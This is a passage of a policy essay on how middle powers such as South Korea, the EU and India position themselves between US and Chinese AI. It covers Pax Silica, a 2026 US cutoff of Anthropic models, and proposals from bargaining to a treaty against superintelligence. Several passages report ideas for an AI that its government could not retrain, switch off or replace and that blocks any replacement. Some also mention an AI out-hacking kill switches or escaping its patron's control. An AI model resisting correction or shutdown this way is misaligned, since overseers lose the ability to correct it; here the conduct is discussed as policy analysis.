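The State Department's main group of AI partners is Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain from minerals to data centers. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) lists seven original signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) names 21 of the 24 that were members as of June. Those 21 include the Emirates, India and the EU, but not Saudi Arabia or Taiwan.

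The *Pax Silica Declaration* places very few obligations on its members. It contains statements of belief and intent, with no quotas, deadlines or penalties, and it doesn't mention China. Its most valuable promise to a middle power is that members "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, which commits Washington to try to provide access but doesn't guarantee it.

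Thirty-five countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity in June 2026. It commits them to favor pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

In November ten governments signed a more specific text, the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the Emirates. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reports that they agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure such as ports and power systems, to coordinate against economic coercion, and to set up five working groups. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign within days.

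The group has announced more spending than can be confirmed. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that works from federal records, could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain*, 2026). The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify and speed up trusted cargo, starting in Panama. Applications closed in August, and by mid-November the outlet still could not confirm a winner.

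The largest physical project is an industrial hub in New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. It would cover about as much land as 3,000 football fields and could use up to 90 million liters of water a day. More than 70 Philippine organizations have formed a network against it, and tens of thousands of people have protested. Local opposition at home is one reason American developers look abroad for sites, but they have met it in the Philippines too.

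*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from China's official Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an "exclusive small circle" and accuses its members of blockading the AI supply chain. This exaggerates what members have agreed to, since a government can sign both declarations and still buy from Chinese companies. Singapore has signed both, and Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips in its data centers.

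### Whether partners could switch to Chinese suppliers

Chips are the American product that partners would find hardest to replace. China doesn't make enough advanced chips for its own developers, and Washington discourages other countries from buying Chinese ones. On the day the Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule, it warned that companies using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American export rules. A week later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on 3,000 Huawei chips by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement within about a day and gave no reason, though American pressure is an obvious explanation.

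Chinese companies have supplied cloud services and telecom networks in the Gulf for years. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have built data centers and telecom networks across Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Qatar and Bahrain. American chip sales have pulled some Gulf AI companies toward American partners, but the Chinese equipment is still in use, and the article describes the shift as fragile.

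Models are the easiest product to switch. AI Frontiers estimated in July 2025 that the best open models trailed closed ones by roughly half a year. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that by December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A government that wants to run a strong model on its own machines can therefore get a better one from China than from the United States. The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, the skill governments most want to keep from attackers. Raschka's and Epoch AI's estimates both leave out models that American companies have not released.

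Figures on foreign use are older and less exact. Researchers from MIT, Hugging Face and other institutions found that Chinese models made up about 17 percent of open-model downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American models. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since one person can download a model many times and a company can serve millions of people from one copy. The figures also include downloads by Chinese users. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek was most popular in China and in countries such as Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where American services are restricted or absent. Companies in American partner countries use Chinese models too. Sakana in Japan has built on DeepSeek's models, and Sarvam in India offers Chinese models to its customers.

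China could restrict its technology as well. On October 16, 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad, but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for future open-source exports. ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

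A country that has already downloaded a Chinese model would lose nothing under these rules, because Beijing can't recall the copy, but it would be less certain of getting the next version. Switching to Chinese models therefore protects a country from an American cutoff but would leave it dependent on Beijing if Chinese developers stopped releasing their weights.

Partners can't switch their large data centers to the Chinese side, because they would have no chips to fill them with. But they can run Chinese models on the American chips in those data centers. A forecast that counts every Nvidia chip abroad as part of an American AI system misses this possibility.

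### When Washington cut off a frontier model

The clearest restriction on foreign access began on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order made no exception for allies or for Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes Fable 5 as essentially Mythos with extra safeguards for public use, and reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

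Officials were worried about hacking. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites one who said Mythos had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company supported letting the government block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process.

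The Commerce Department restored access in stages, ending an 18-day ban. On June 26 it let "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). All of these partners were American companies and agencies. On June 30 the department lifted the remaining restrictions, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day.

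The ban was most awkward for the EU. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the ban blocked it within days. On June 25, with the ban still in force, the European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration, including its promise to trusted partners. Asked about the ban that day, a State Department representative told The National that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive."

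The ban has ended, but a future administration could try its legal method again on any American model unless a court or Congress rules it out. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce treated answering a user over the internet as an export. The department had written in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department clearer authority, was still pending in Congress. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

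In a second case, the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers in late September 2026 to stop giving Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, on the grounds that the United States should test American models first. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), citing Politico, reported that the companies didn't object and that Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new Mythos 5.1. By October 11 the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute has since resumed testing and published results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

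In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's secrecy keeps the same institute uninformed. In reality, Britain lost access at the White House's request and regained it about two weeks later. The scenario was right that such access is fragile. It was arguably too pessimistic about Britain's chances of recovering it, though nobody has published an account of why the US government changed its mind.

The rules were still unclear in the autumn. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published its framework for model releases, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the framework barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes similar uncertainty about the "trusted partner" program, which gives companies early access to the most advanced models.

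American companies have also restricted access themselves. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. In April 2026, it first released Mythos only to selected organizations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI first gave its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

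These cases weaken the assumption that Washington will keep supplying its partners, but mainly for the best models. Chip exports continued, and on July 10, ten days after lifting the ban, the administration relaxed the chip rules for the Emirates. The risk of losing access is also greatest for the most useful models, because the abilities that make a model valuable to an ally also worry officials. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, called the ban "a massive wake-up call" in BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*. Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so Gomez has a commercial interest in saying this, but the ban does support his argument.

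Cutting allies off from American models wouldn't immediately shrink the American side of a forecast, because SK Hynix would still sell memory to Nvidia and ASML would still service machines in Taiwan. But it would remove part of what South Korea and the Netherlands get in return, so their governments would have less reason to turn away Chinese customers.

### Whether they want the same outcome

Partners share some of Washington's aims. None wants to depend on one country for minerals or chips, and most of those with American bases would rather not see China dominate AI. But they don't necessarily want the United States to reach AGI first no matter how fast it has to move. In *AI 2027*, European leaders buy American technology and still demand a pause.

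Partners also find it hard to agree with Washington's goal when American officials disagree about what it is. AI Frontiers describes three versions of that goal. If officials expect AI to decide wars, they will share the best models with only a few partners that are indispensable and good at guarding secrets. If they want market share, they will sell to anyone who can pay. If they want a sphere of influence, they will offer access in exchange for exclusive deals. In June 2026 Washington was acting on the first two at once, banning foreigners from using two models while recruiting 35 countries to a declaration on AI opportunity.

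Eleven months before the ban, the essay warned that after the Diffusion Rule "no one should be too sure of their odds in the next round," and in June even top-tier allies lost access.

### Alignment, hedging and neutrality

A country aligns when it gives up business with one superpower to get better access to the other's technology. A hedging country deals with both, but gets the best terms from neither because each superpower worries about leaks to the other. A neutral country refuses exclusive terms from both, so it gives up early access to frontier models and any assurance about chips, and has to rely on what anyone can buy or download.

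AI Frontiers argues that the superpowers' choices determine how much other countries can hedge between them. A country with something to sell can deal with both superpowers as long as AI is mainly a commercial product. If both restrict their best models for military reasons, it will probably have to choose a patron. The choice is hardest if the United States restricts its models while China spreads cheap ones, because a country then has to weigh an expensive place at the frontier against a cheaper one behind it. In late 2026 the world looked most like this third case, although the American restrictions had been brief.

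| | Diffusion Rule tier | Pax Silica | What it has given up | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Top | Founder; signed in San Francisco | Sales of its best memory to China | Aligned |
| UAE | Middle | Member; signed in San Francisco | New AI ties with China | Mostly aligned |
| EU | Ten of 27 members in the top tier | Member since June 2026 | Sales of advanced Dutch machines to China | Aligned on equipment, independent on regulation |
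| India | Middle | Member since February 2026; signed in San Francisco | Little | Hedging |
| Saudi Arabia | Middle | Not among the named members | Little | Hedging |

South Korea has the strongest record of alignment with the United States. It was a founding member of Pax Silica, and its companies have lost Chinese sales of high-bandwidth memory because of an American rule. It is also funding its own AI models because it fears losing access to foreign ones. This guards against a cutoff by the United States as much as by any other country, but it does not help China.

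The Emirates have agreed to more than any other Gulf state, most importantly to cut their AI ties with China. Their alignment with the United States is still incomplete, because the country already contains Chinese equipment and because its government chose sides in return for chips and could reconsider if the chips stopped coming.

The EU is hard to classify because its members and institutions decide different things. Dutch export controls have cost ASML, a European company, more than any declaration has. The Commission signed up to Pax Silica while it was still denied access to Mythos. But the EU enforces its own AI law on American companies, the Dutch oppose the MATCH Act, and Spain still uses Huawei equipment. Europeans have mostly accepted American limits on their sales to China but resisted those on how they govern themselves.

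India joined Pax Silica at its own AI summit in February 2026 (Lokmat Times, 2026) and signed the San Francisco text in November. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes protecting supply chains under that text as a "shared endeavour." Neither text required India to give up much. India relies on American chips and welcomes American data centers, while Sarvam offers Chinese models. AI Frontiers uses India as its example of a country that balances between the superpowers, and India's conduct since then has fit that description.

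Saudi Arabia leans toward the United States because Humain needs Nvidia's chips and Washington's licenses. But the country still runs Chinese cloud and telecom equipment, including in smart-city projects such as NEOM, and it has made fewer public promises than the Emirates. This may reflect what Washington has asked for so far more than what Saudi Arabia prefers. If American officials offer Humain the license exemption that G42 received, they will probably ask for similar terms.

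None of the five is neutral, and none could easily become neutral while it depends on American chips. A forecaster can reasonably count Korean memory chips and Dutch chipmaking machines on the American side for the next few years. Data centers in India and Saudi Arabia should be counted separately, because the two governments have not agreed to keep Chinese models or customers out of them.

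## What middle powers could do

Policy writers have proposed four strategies for governments that depend on American chips. A middle power could commit to one superpower, bargain with things the superpower needs, pool money with others to build a frontier model, or try to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds people in every strategically important field.

### Alignment and the Vassal's Wager

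Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls committing to one superpower the most coherent path for many middle powers. A middle power can't afford to build everything itself, and splitting its business among rival suppliers makes them all suspicious. A superpower wants its partners' capital, electricity and sites, so it will offer a committed partner better access at lower cost. As long as the superpower remains able and willing to supply the best technology, the partner gets it without paying to develop it.

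The Emirates are the main example of a middle power that used its money and energy to get good terms before committing, which is why Chatham House calls them "a valued partner, not a vassal state." But the terms of a partnership can get worse afterward. G42's exemption from chip licenses, for example, has an expiry date.

The weakest premise is that the superpower will stay willing to supply AI. Chatham House warned in a paper last updated in March 2026 that alignment is a bet on one supplier. Three months later, Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. In *The Moonshot* (2026), Leicht writes that American officials didn't seriously consider the effect on allies. Chatham House recommends "informed dependence", in which a country gets its guarantees in writing, including the conditions for suspending them, keeps engineers who can evaluate foreign systems, and prepares a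 way out. The advice is sensible, but a written guarantee would have helped in June only if the officials drafting the ban had taken it into account.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) makes a harsher objection, which it calls the Vassal's Wager. It assumes that AI will automate most AI research and that the leader's advantage will then grow until no other country can resist it. An ally comes out well only if four conditions hold:

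1. Its patron builds this AI before the rival superpower does.
2. The patron keeps control of the AI.
3. The patron avoids a major war, although a rival that sees itself losing may attack.
4. The patron then respects its ally's sovereignty, although nobody can make it do so.

Suppose the four conditions have chances of 80, 70, 80 and 70 percent, each given that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is then about 31 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real ones, but the combined chance falls quickly with each added condition. Even at 90 percent each, the ally's chance is 66 percent, and a 50 percent chance requires the four to average about 84 percent.

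This argument against aligning with a superpower is weaker than it first appears, because most of the danger comes from the race itself. A neutral country also suffers if the winner loses control of its AI or the superpowers go to war. With the same 70 and 80 percent chances of avoiding those outcomes, and a 50 percent chance that the winner respects a country that never took sides, the neutral country's odds are 28 percent. On these numbers, the ally gains very little from its alliance but doesn't lose by it either.

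An ally can try to improve the fourth condition in advance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could show other governments that it would not use powerful AI against them. The United States could write respect for sovereignty into its model specs (the documents that describe how a model should behave), design hardware that keeps AIs from having certain capabilities, and restrict who in the government may use the strongest systems.

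Such a promise is hard to make binding. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney discusses the same problem for China and points out that international pressure no longer works on a country with overwhelming superiority. The promise might be binding if the country's AI refused to help overthrow foreign governments and also blocked attempts to build a replacement without that rule. Delaney suspects that the United States would be reluctant to constrain itself this much.

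### Bargaining with what the leader needs

Leicht prefers that middle powers make themselves hard to do without. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, he advises them to find a sector that AI progress must rely on to have real-world effects, and to build their economic and foreign policy around it. An AI might design a cancer drug, for instance, but somebody still has to run the trials and build the plant. If intelligence becomes cheap, the things AI needs to be useful become more valuable. Europe, Japan and South Korea have many of these things, in both chipmaking and ordinary manufacturing.

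In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he described a deal in which a country quickly builds data centers for American AI companies, and the companies promise in return to sell it any model they sell in the United States. He would have the country sign with the companies rather than with Washington, because quarrels over other subjects too easily upset agreements with Washington. A company with billions of dollars at stake abroad would then lobby against cutting off the country's access.

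The June ban gives mixed evidence for this idea. Anthropic publicly opposed the ban but still had to obey within 90 minutes, so a contract with the company would not have kept any foreign customer connected. But the ban lasted only 18 days. A company's lobbying seems more likely to shorten a cutoff than to prevent one.

A larger problem is that the United States could use AI and robots to build the missing factories at home. Leicht accepts that it has an incentive to do so. He proposes that middle powers modernize their plants so that American companies would rather use them than replace them, and that they screen foreign buyers who understand the plants' future value better than the current owners do. This could work for a long time if building factories and running clinical trials remain slow, but it would work much less well if robots can build a factory in months.

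Forethought, a research group that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI, proposes that middle powers bargain harder. It expects American companies to build superintelligence first but is unsure whether the United States would beat China without help, which gives middle powers leverage. They would keep supplying chips and equipment, and in return their companies would get frontier models on the same commercial terms as American ones, with comparable access for their armed forces.

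Forethought thinks such access might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. Makers of general-purpose technologies often capture only a small part of the value they create. Much of the rest goes to the owners of factories, skills and customer relationships, most of which are outside the United States. Competition among several AI companies could also keep prices low.

The bargain needs a credible alternative, and the only other source of frontier AI is China. Middle powers would therefore have to be willing to supply China with semiconductor equipment and chips if Washington refused them access. Forethought concedes that this is far outside what governments now consider acceptable. The Dutch and Japanese governments would also have to defy American export rules that could cripple their own companies, and South Korea would be supplying North Korea's main ally. These countries would regret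 carrying out the threat so much that it gives them little leverage, though a few more bans like the one in June might change that.

Even a good bargain can fail later, because a United States with superintelligence might no longer need its suppliers. Forethought therefore suggests that allies demand kill switches on American data centers, so that they could destroy the machines if Washington withdrew access to AI. It credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. A related proposal is to put the data centers somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

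The switches would have to cover every important data center, including secret ones, and keep working against an AI that might be much better at hacking than the people guarding them. They would also give Chinese or Russian hackers an attractive target. Forethought expects governments to consider the idea only late, once they fully understand what AGI means for their security. By then, according to Forethought, the allies will have less power to insist on it.

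The basic reason for this loss of leverage is that chips can become a smaller part of what makes AI improve. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of current progress to better algorithms and half to more hardware. On that estimate, if the allies could stop all new hardware today, progress would slow by half. Once AI speeds up algorithmic research fourfold, hardware accounts for only a fifth of the total. At a tenfold speedup it accounts for 9 percent:

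| Speed of algorithmic research | Share of progress lost if hardware stops growing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% |
| 4 times ordinary | 20% |
| 10 times ordinary | 9% |

The table understates the damage, because researchers need chips for experiments, so a freeze would eventually slow algorithmic progress too. It also omits a second reason the allies' position is weakening. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that superpowers would build domestic supply chains within "a handful of years" if suppliers cut them off. That seems too fast for EUV machines at the normal pace of engineering, but AI that can replace human researchers could presumably also help develop an alternative to ASML's machines.

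The last part of Forethought's plan is a demand that superintelligence refuse to attack middle powers or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else, and would give up only the ability to conquer its allies, which it may not want anyway. But for the refusal to be reliable, American leaders would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off or replace it, which means handing it a large part of their political and military power. To verify this, inspectors would have to judge whether the AI could defeat a government trying to remove it, as well as examining the training run.

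As a smaller demand, Forethought wants middle powers to start asking now to see the model specs of powerful AI that the American government uses. This seems the most practical item in the plan, since agreeing would require little of Washington and allies would learn something useful from a refusal.

### A $500 billion frontier model

Leicht's *Moonshot* essay, written just after the June ban, asks what it would cost to stop depending on American models altogether. He proposes a jointly owned laboratory and gives a rough price of $500 billion over four years. Its items add up to slightly less or slightly more than that:

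| Item | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class Nvidia chips, with data centers | 275–300 |
| Payments to reduce political opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buyouts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented and requisitioned compute for the early months | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign coding agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The chips would need 5 to 6 gigawatts, so the price is $50 billion to $55 billion per gigawatt. That is a third to almost half more than Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE. Leicht budgets extra because the people running the project would have little experience and would be entering a crowded market. The rental budget also looks reasonable, since Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for xAI's Colossus cluster, and at that rate $25 billion would rent a similar cluster for 20 months.

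The staff budget covers about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical employees. They would get cash instead of shares because the laboratory would not go public early. At the quoted pay of $5 million to $8 million a year, the senior researchers would cost $3 billion to $5 billion over four years. Leicht allows $10 billion, but the difference is minor in a budget of this size.

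The $80 billion for politics would fund cheaper electricity, payments to regions that host data centers, and dividends for people the project harms. Leicht calls it "effectively a package of bribes," but notes that governments spent hundreds of billions to shield their economies from Covid and high energy prices.

Five American companies will spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The allied project's four-year budget equals about nine months of that spending. It averages $125 billion a year, a little less than the average for one of the five companies. The American companies also need compute to serve billions of users, so the comparison understates the project's relative size.

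A comparison of chips is less encouraging. If each Blackwell chip equals about 2.5 H100s, the project would have 7.5 million H100-equivalents after four years. In the compute forecast for *AI 2027*, the leading company uses 15 to 20 million at the end of 2027. The project could therefore finish in 2030 or later with at most half the compute its strongest rival had used three years earlier. Leicht says his figures may be well off, and this one is probably too low if American companies keep expanding.

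In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht expected the project's cost to grow by about $100 billion for every six months that governments waited. At that rate, the cost was about $600 billion in December 2026 and would reach about $800 billion after another year's delay.

The case for paying this much has four premises:

1. The best models give their owners such an advantage that a model a few months behind is not enough.
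2. The United States can't be relied on to share them.
3. A group of democracies can raise the money and stay together for four years.
4. Washington will let the project buy the chips and coding agents it needs.

On the first premise, many people would prefer a cheaper "fast follower," a company that stays a few months behind the leaders. Leicht argues that if Washington cuts off access to the best models, a follower can no longer learn from them and will fall too far behind to protect anyone. If it doesn't, countries can buy those models and don't need a follower. This argument leaves out temporary interruptions, like the one in June 2026. A follower's model would be useful during an interruption of 18 days or six months, even if it would not help much in a permanent one.

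The third premise has prominent critics. The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* reports that Elbridge Colby, the American under secretary of defense for policy, wrote in July 2026 that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment. Leicht partly agrees. He expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to stay out at first because they value their American security ties, which leaves the EU, Canada and Australia. The cost would be about half a percent of their combined GDP each year. To stop members from leaving, he would have them commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start in a form they can't take back.

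The second and fourth premises are in tension because Washington has to be too unreliable to sell allies its models but reliable enough to sell them 3 million chips for a rival project. Leicht offers two reasons why it might still sell the chips. Nvidia likes having many customers and has influence with the administration, although he warns that this influence might wane. The coalition could also threaten to withhold equipment and materials if the Americans cut off its chips, a plan he calls the "coercion shield." The coalition would be asking only to keep buying chips, which is easier to grant than a change in American domestic policy.

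The coalition would have the least protection if only the most likely members joined. The EU has ASML and Zeiss, but South Korea has the memory chip makers. Halting EUV deliveries would cut chip output by only about 8 percent in the first year, while Washington could stop chip shipments to the project the same day. The coalition could respond faster by ending service on existing machines, but most are in Taiwan and South Korea, which it would want to recruit.

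Leicht doesn't expect the project to happen. He says that some readers will take his essay as a plan and others as proof that the idea is absurd. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises it as the best writing on sovereign AI but worries that it could become an argument for doing nothing. The worry is justified because the essay treats every cheaper option as failing at the main task. Yet the less ambitious programs in Japan and South Korea have other purposes, such as robots and emergency services, and may succeed at those.

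### Pooling without a frontier model

Two think tanks have proposed joint efforts that stop short of building a frontier model, but they disagree about how closely middle powers should align with Washington. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie paper, proposes that democracies build data centers inside an American-led group. Members would approve one another's projects quickly, secure critical minerals together and share research on AI safety. The United States would gain sites outside its congested grids without relying only on Gulf monarchies, and its partners would gain tax revenue and a say in the rules.

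They think governments should work on permits and grid connections before they spend money on subsidies. Their median estimate for bringing a data center from approval to operation is 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany. Developers already have plenty of capital, so a country that can approve a site quickly has something to offer without paying them.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also think hosting data centers could give middle powers leverage. A host that could credibly threaten to take even a single-digit share of the world's compute offline might be able to hurt those who rely on it, much as OPEC members can hurt oil buyers. Here too, it would be difficult to make the threat credible. If the German government switched off an American company's data center, for example, it would also cut off German customers and endanger the alliance that the coalition is meant to strengthen.

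Brookings rejects that kind of pressure. It recommends that middle powers treat mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on all sides, and keep some shared capacity of their own alongside the American-led group. In its view, they should concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where buyers care who controls the system. They should not compete on price in ordinary factory robots, since China accounted for 54 percent of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024.

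Its main tool is government purchasing. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works each year. Committing 1 percent of this to jointly developed AI would create €20 billion of orders a year, twice the total public money planned for the gigafactories. Japanese and South Korean suppliers could bid in Europe, and European suppliers could bid in Asia. Firm orders also help a company borrow, as early airline orders helped Airbus. By contrast, the European cloud project Gaia-X had little capital and nobody responsible for a product, and it never produced a competitor to the American companies.

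Brookings expects even this more modest plan to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, far more than the tens of billions that existing European and national funds could supply. Some of the required money would come from what governments already spend, which makes it easier to find than Leicht's $500 billion.

Washington may object even to limited cooperation. In August 2026 Reuters reported on an undated draft State Department letter saying that members of Pax Silica could not also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organization, but Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a European and Asian project. Nobody has confirmed that the department sent the letter.

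### Preventing superintelligence

The team that coined the Vassal's Wager concludes that middle powers should try to stop the race and has drafted an agreement for doing so. Other such plans depend on the superpowers agreeing first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from MIRI, a California institute that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, starts with a coalition led by the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes another report, which proposes a "verified slowdown" that would spread the last stage of development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The middle-power agreement would begin without either superpower and press both to join a verification system like MIRI's.

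It would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Rich countries would find the population threshold harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together produce well over a quarter of the world's GDP but have only about 9 percent of its people. The EU and India together would meet both thresholds, though the GDP threshold only narrowly. Without India, the group would need several other populous countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. India would therefore be a valuable member, but it would be hard to recruit because it has so far avoided commitments to either side.

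Members would stop selling AI hardware and software to countries outside the verification system and would restrict imports of AI services from them. The agreement would also define red lines in AI research. Penalties would increase with the danger of the line crossed, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In the most extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense. MIRI's *Summary* of its own draft likewise accepts narrow cyber and military operations against facilities as a last resort.

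Members would fix the penalties in advance so that a superpower knew what it faced before it crossed a line, and so that they acted together and it could not easily punish one of them alone. As membership grew, so would the disadvantages of staying out. If one superpower joined, the other would face nearly all the world's markets and suppliers at once.

The economic part has an advantage over bargaining because its aim is delay. A cutoff of chipmaking machines that slowed AI for three years would partly succeed even if Washington never gave in, whereas it would fail as a way to win model access. However, the cutoff would slow the United States more than China, which already has to manage without EUV machines. Unless the coalition could also restrain China, perhaps by closing its markets to Chinese exports, American leaders would have a strong reason to resist.

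In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht makes a related objection to any pause. He argues that a slowdown applied equally to both superpowers would still hurt the United States more, because so much of its strategy is a bet on AGI, while China would gain time to improve its chipmaking. He would rather ban closed loops in which AI improves itself, since governments could hardly monitor them.

The United States could also pressure individual members, offering one government cheap chips to leave and threatening another with tariffs. The drafters acknowledge this danger and suggest heavy penalties for defectors, but they think a coalition would hold together only if its members were deeply convinced of the risk. An ally would be easy to tempt if it expected to do well under American dominance, but not if it expected extinction or the end of its independence.

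The military part is much less likely to work against a nuclear-armed superpower. For such threats between China and the United States, Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, 60 percent that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks, and 60 percent that the United States would back down. The combined chance is about 25 percent. A middle-power coalition may be just as afraid, but it has fewer weapons and depends more on American protection. If its chances at the second and third steps were 30 percent each, again only as an illustration, the combined chance would be about 6 percent.

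France, Britain, India and other nuclear-armed middle powers could go further and threaten a nuclear strike. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that this probably wouldn't work. AI research advances gradually, so nobody can say exactly which step would justify a nuclear strike, and a nuclear strike can't start small. A superpower could keep taking small steps and reasonably expect no one to start a nuclear war over any of them. It could also move its computers underground.

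The agreement therefore depends mainly on applying economic pressure early. Its drafters acknowledge that once superpowers believe superintelligence is close, they may accept even complete isolation for a chance to win. But before then, few middle-power governments are likely to believe the danger is serious enough to risk a break with Washington or Beijing.

### What each strategy assumes about speed

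*The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says that how much middle powers can do depends largely on whether better models keep requiring enormous resources and whether AI can speed up its own development. The proposals make different assumptions about both.

| Strategy | Assumption about AI progress | Main difficulty if progress is much faster |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment (Chatham House) | Takes no position on AGI; its advice is for the medium to long term | The ally has no recourse if its patron changes its mind |
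| Industrial bottlenecks (Leicht) | Factories, trials and supply chains continue to limit what AI can do | Robots and AI rebuild the bottleneck elsewhere |
| Chips for access, then safeguards (Forethought) | An intelligence explosion is likely, but leaves time to negotiate | The leader no longer needs its suppliers |
| Allied frontier model (Leicht) | The frontier matters greatly and a newcomer can reach it in about two years | The contest ends before the model is ready |
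| Compute coalition (Carnegie) | Sites that open in two to three years will still matter | Companies have already placed the decisive compute |
| Joint industrial AI (Brookings) | Industrial markets remain open into 2028–2030 | Foreign systems are already in place |
| Prevention agreement | Automated AI research is coming, but treaties can come first | Superpowers prefer isolation to losing |

If AI improves steadily into the 2030s, the cheaper plans look best. A country can speed up permitting, buy useful systems for its hospitals and keep its factories competitive, and none of this is wasted if AGI never comes. Leicht and Dean Ball favor this course in a paper for the Foundation for American Innovation, arguing that middle powers can still lead in adapting AI to their governments and economies if they secure access to imported models.

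A transition in 2027 or 2028 leaves too little time for most of these plans. Leicht estimates that an allied laboratory that opened in January 2027 might have its first frontier model in early 2029. The prevention agreement would matter most in this case, but dozens of governments would have to agree to it within months. Alignment is the only strategy that most allies have already adopted, so they will probably be left with it and whatever promises they have obtained by then.

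Bargaining has the best chance of working if the transition comes around 2030. Allied chips and machines would still limit growth for several years, and governments would have time to trade them for written access guarantees and the right to see American model specs. They would have to choose their aim carefully. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold ASML's machines to win access to models, protect a joint laboratory or slow the race, but Washington would start paying for a replacement after the first serious threat.

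## Does adding other countries change the outcome?

If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, other countries probably can't change who builds it first. They have a better chance of influencing how carefully the leader proceeds and what everyone else gets afterward. Their chances are much better if AGI arrives in the 2030s. Whether a two-player scenario is a fair simplification therefore depends on which outcome the reader is interested in.

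### When a forecaster can leave a country out

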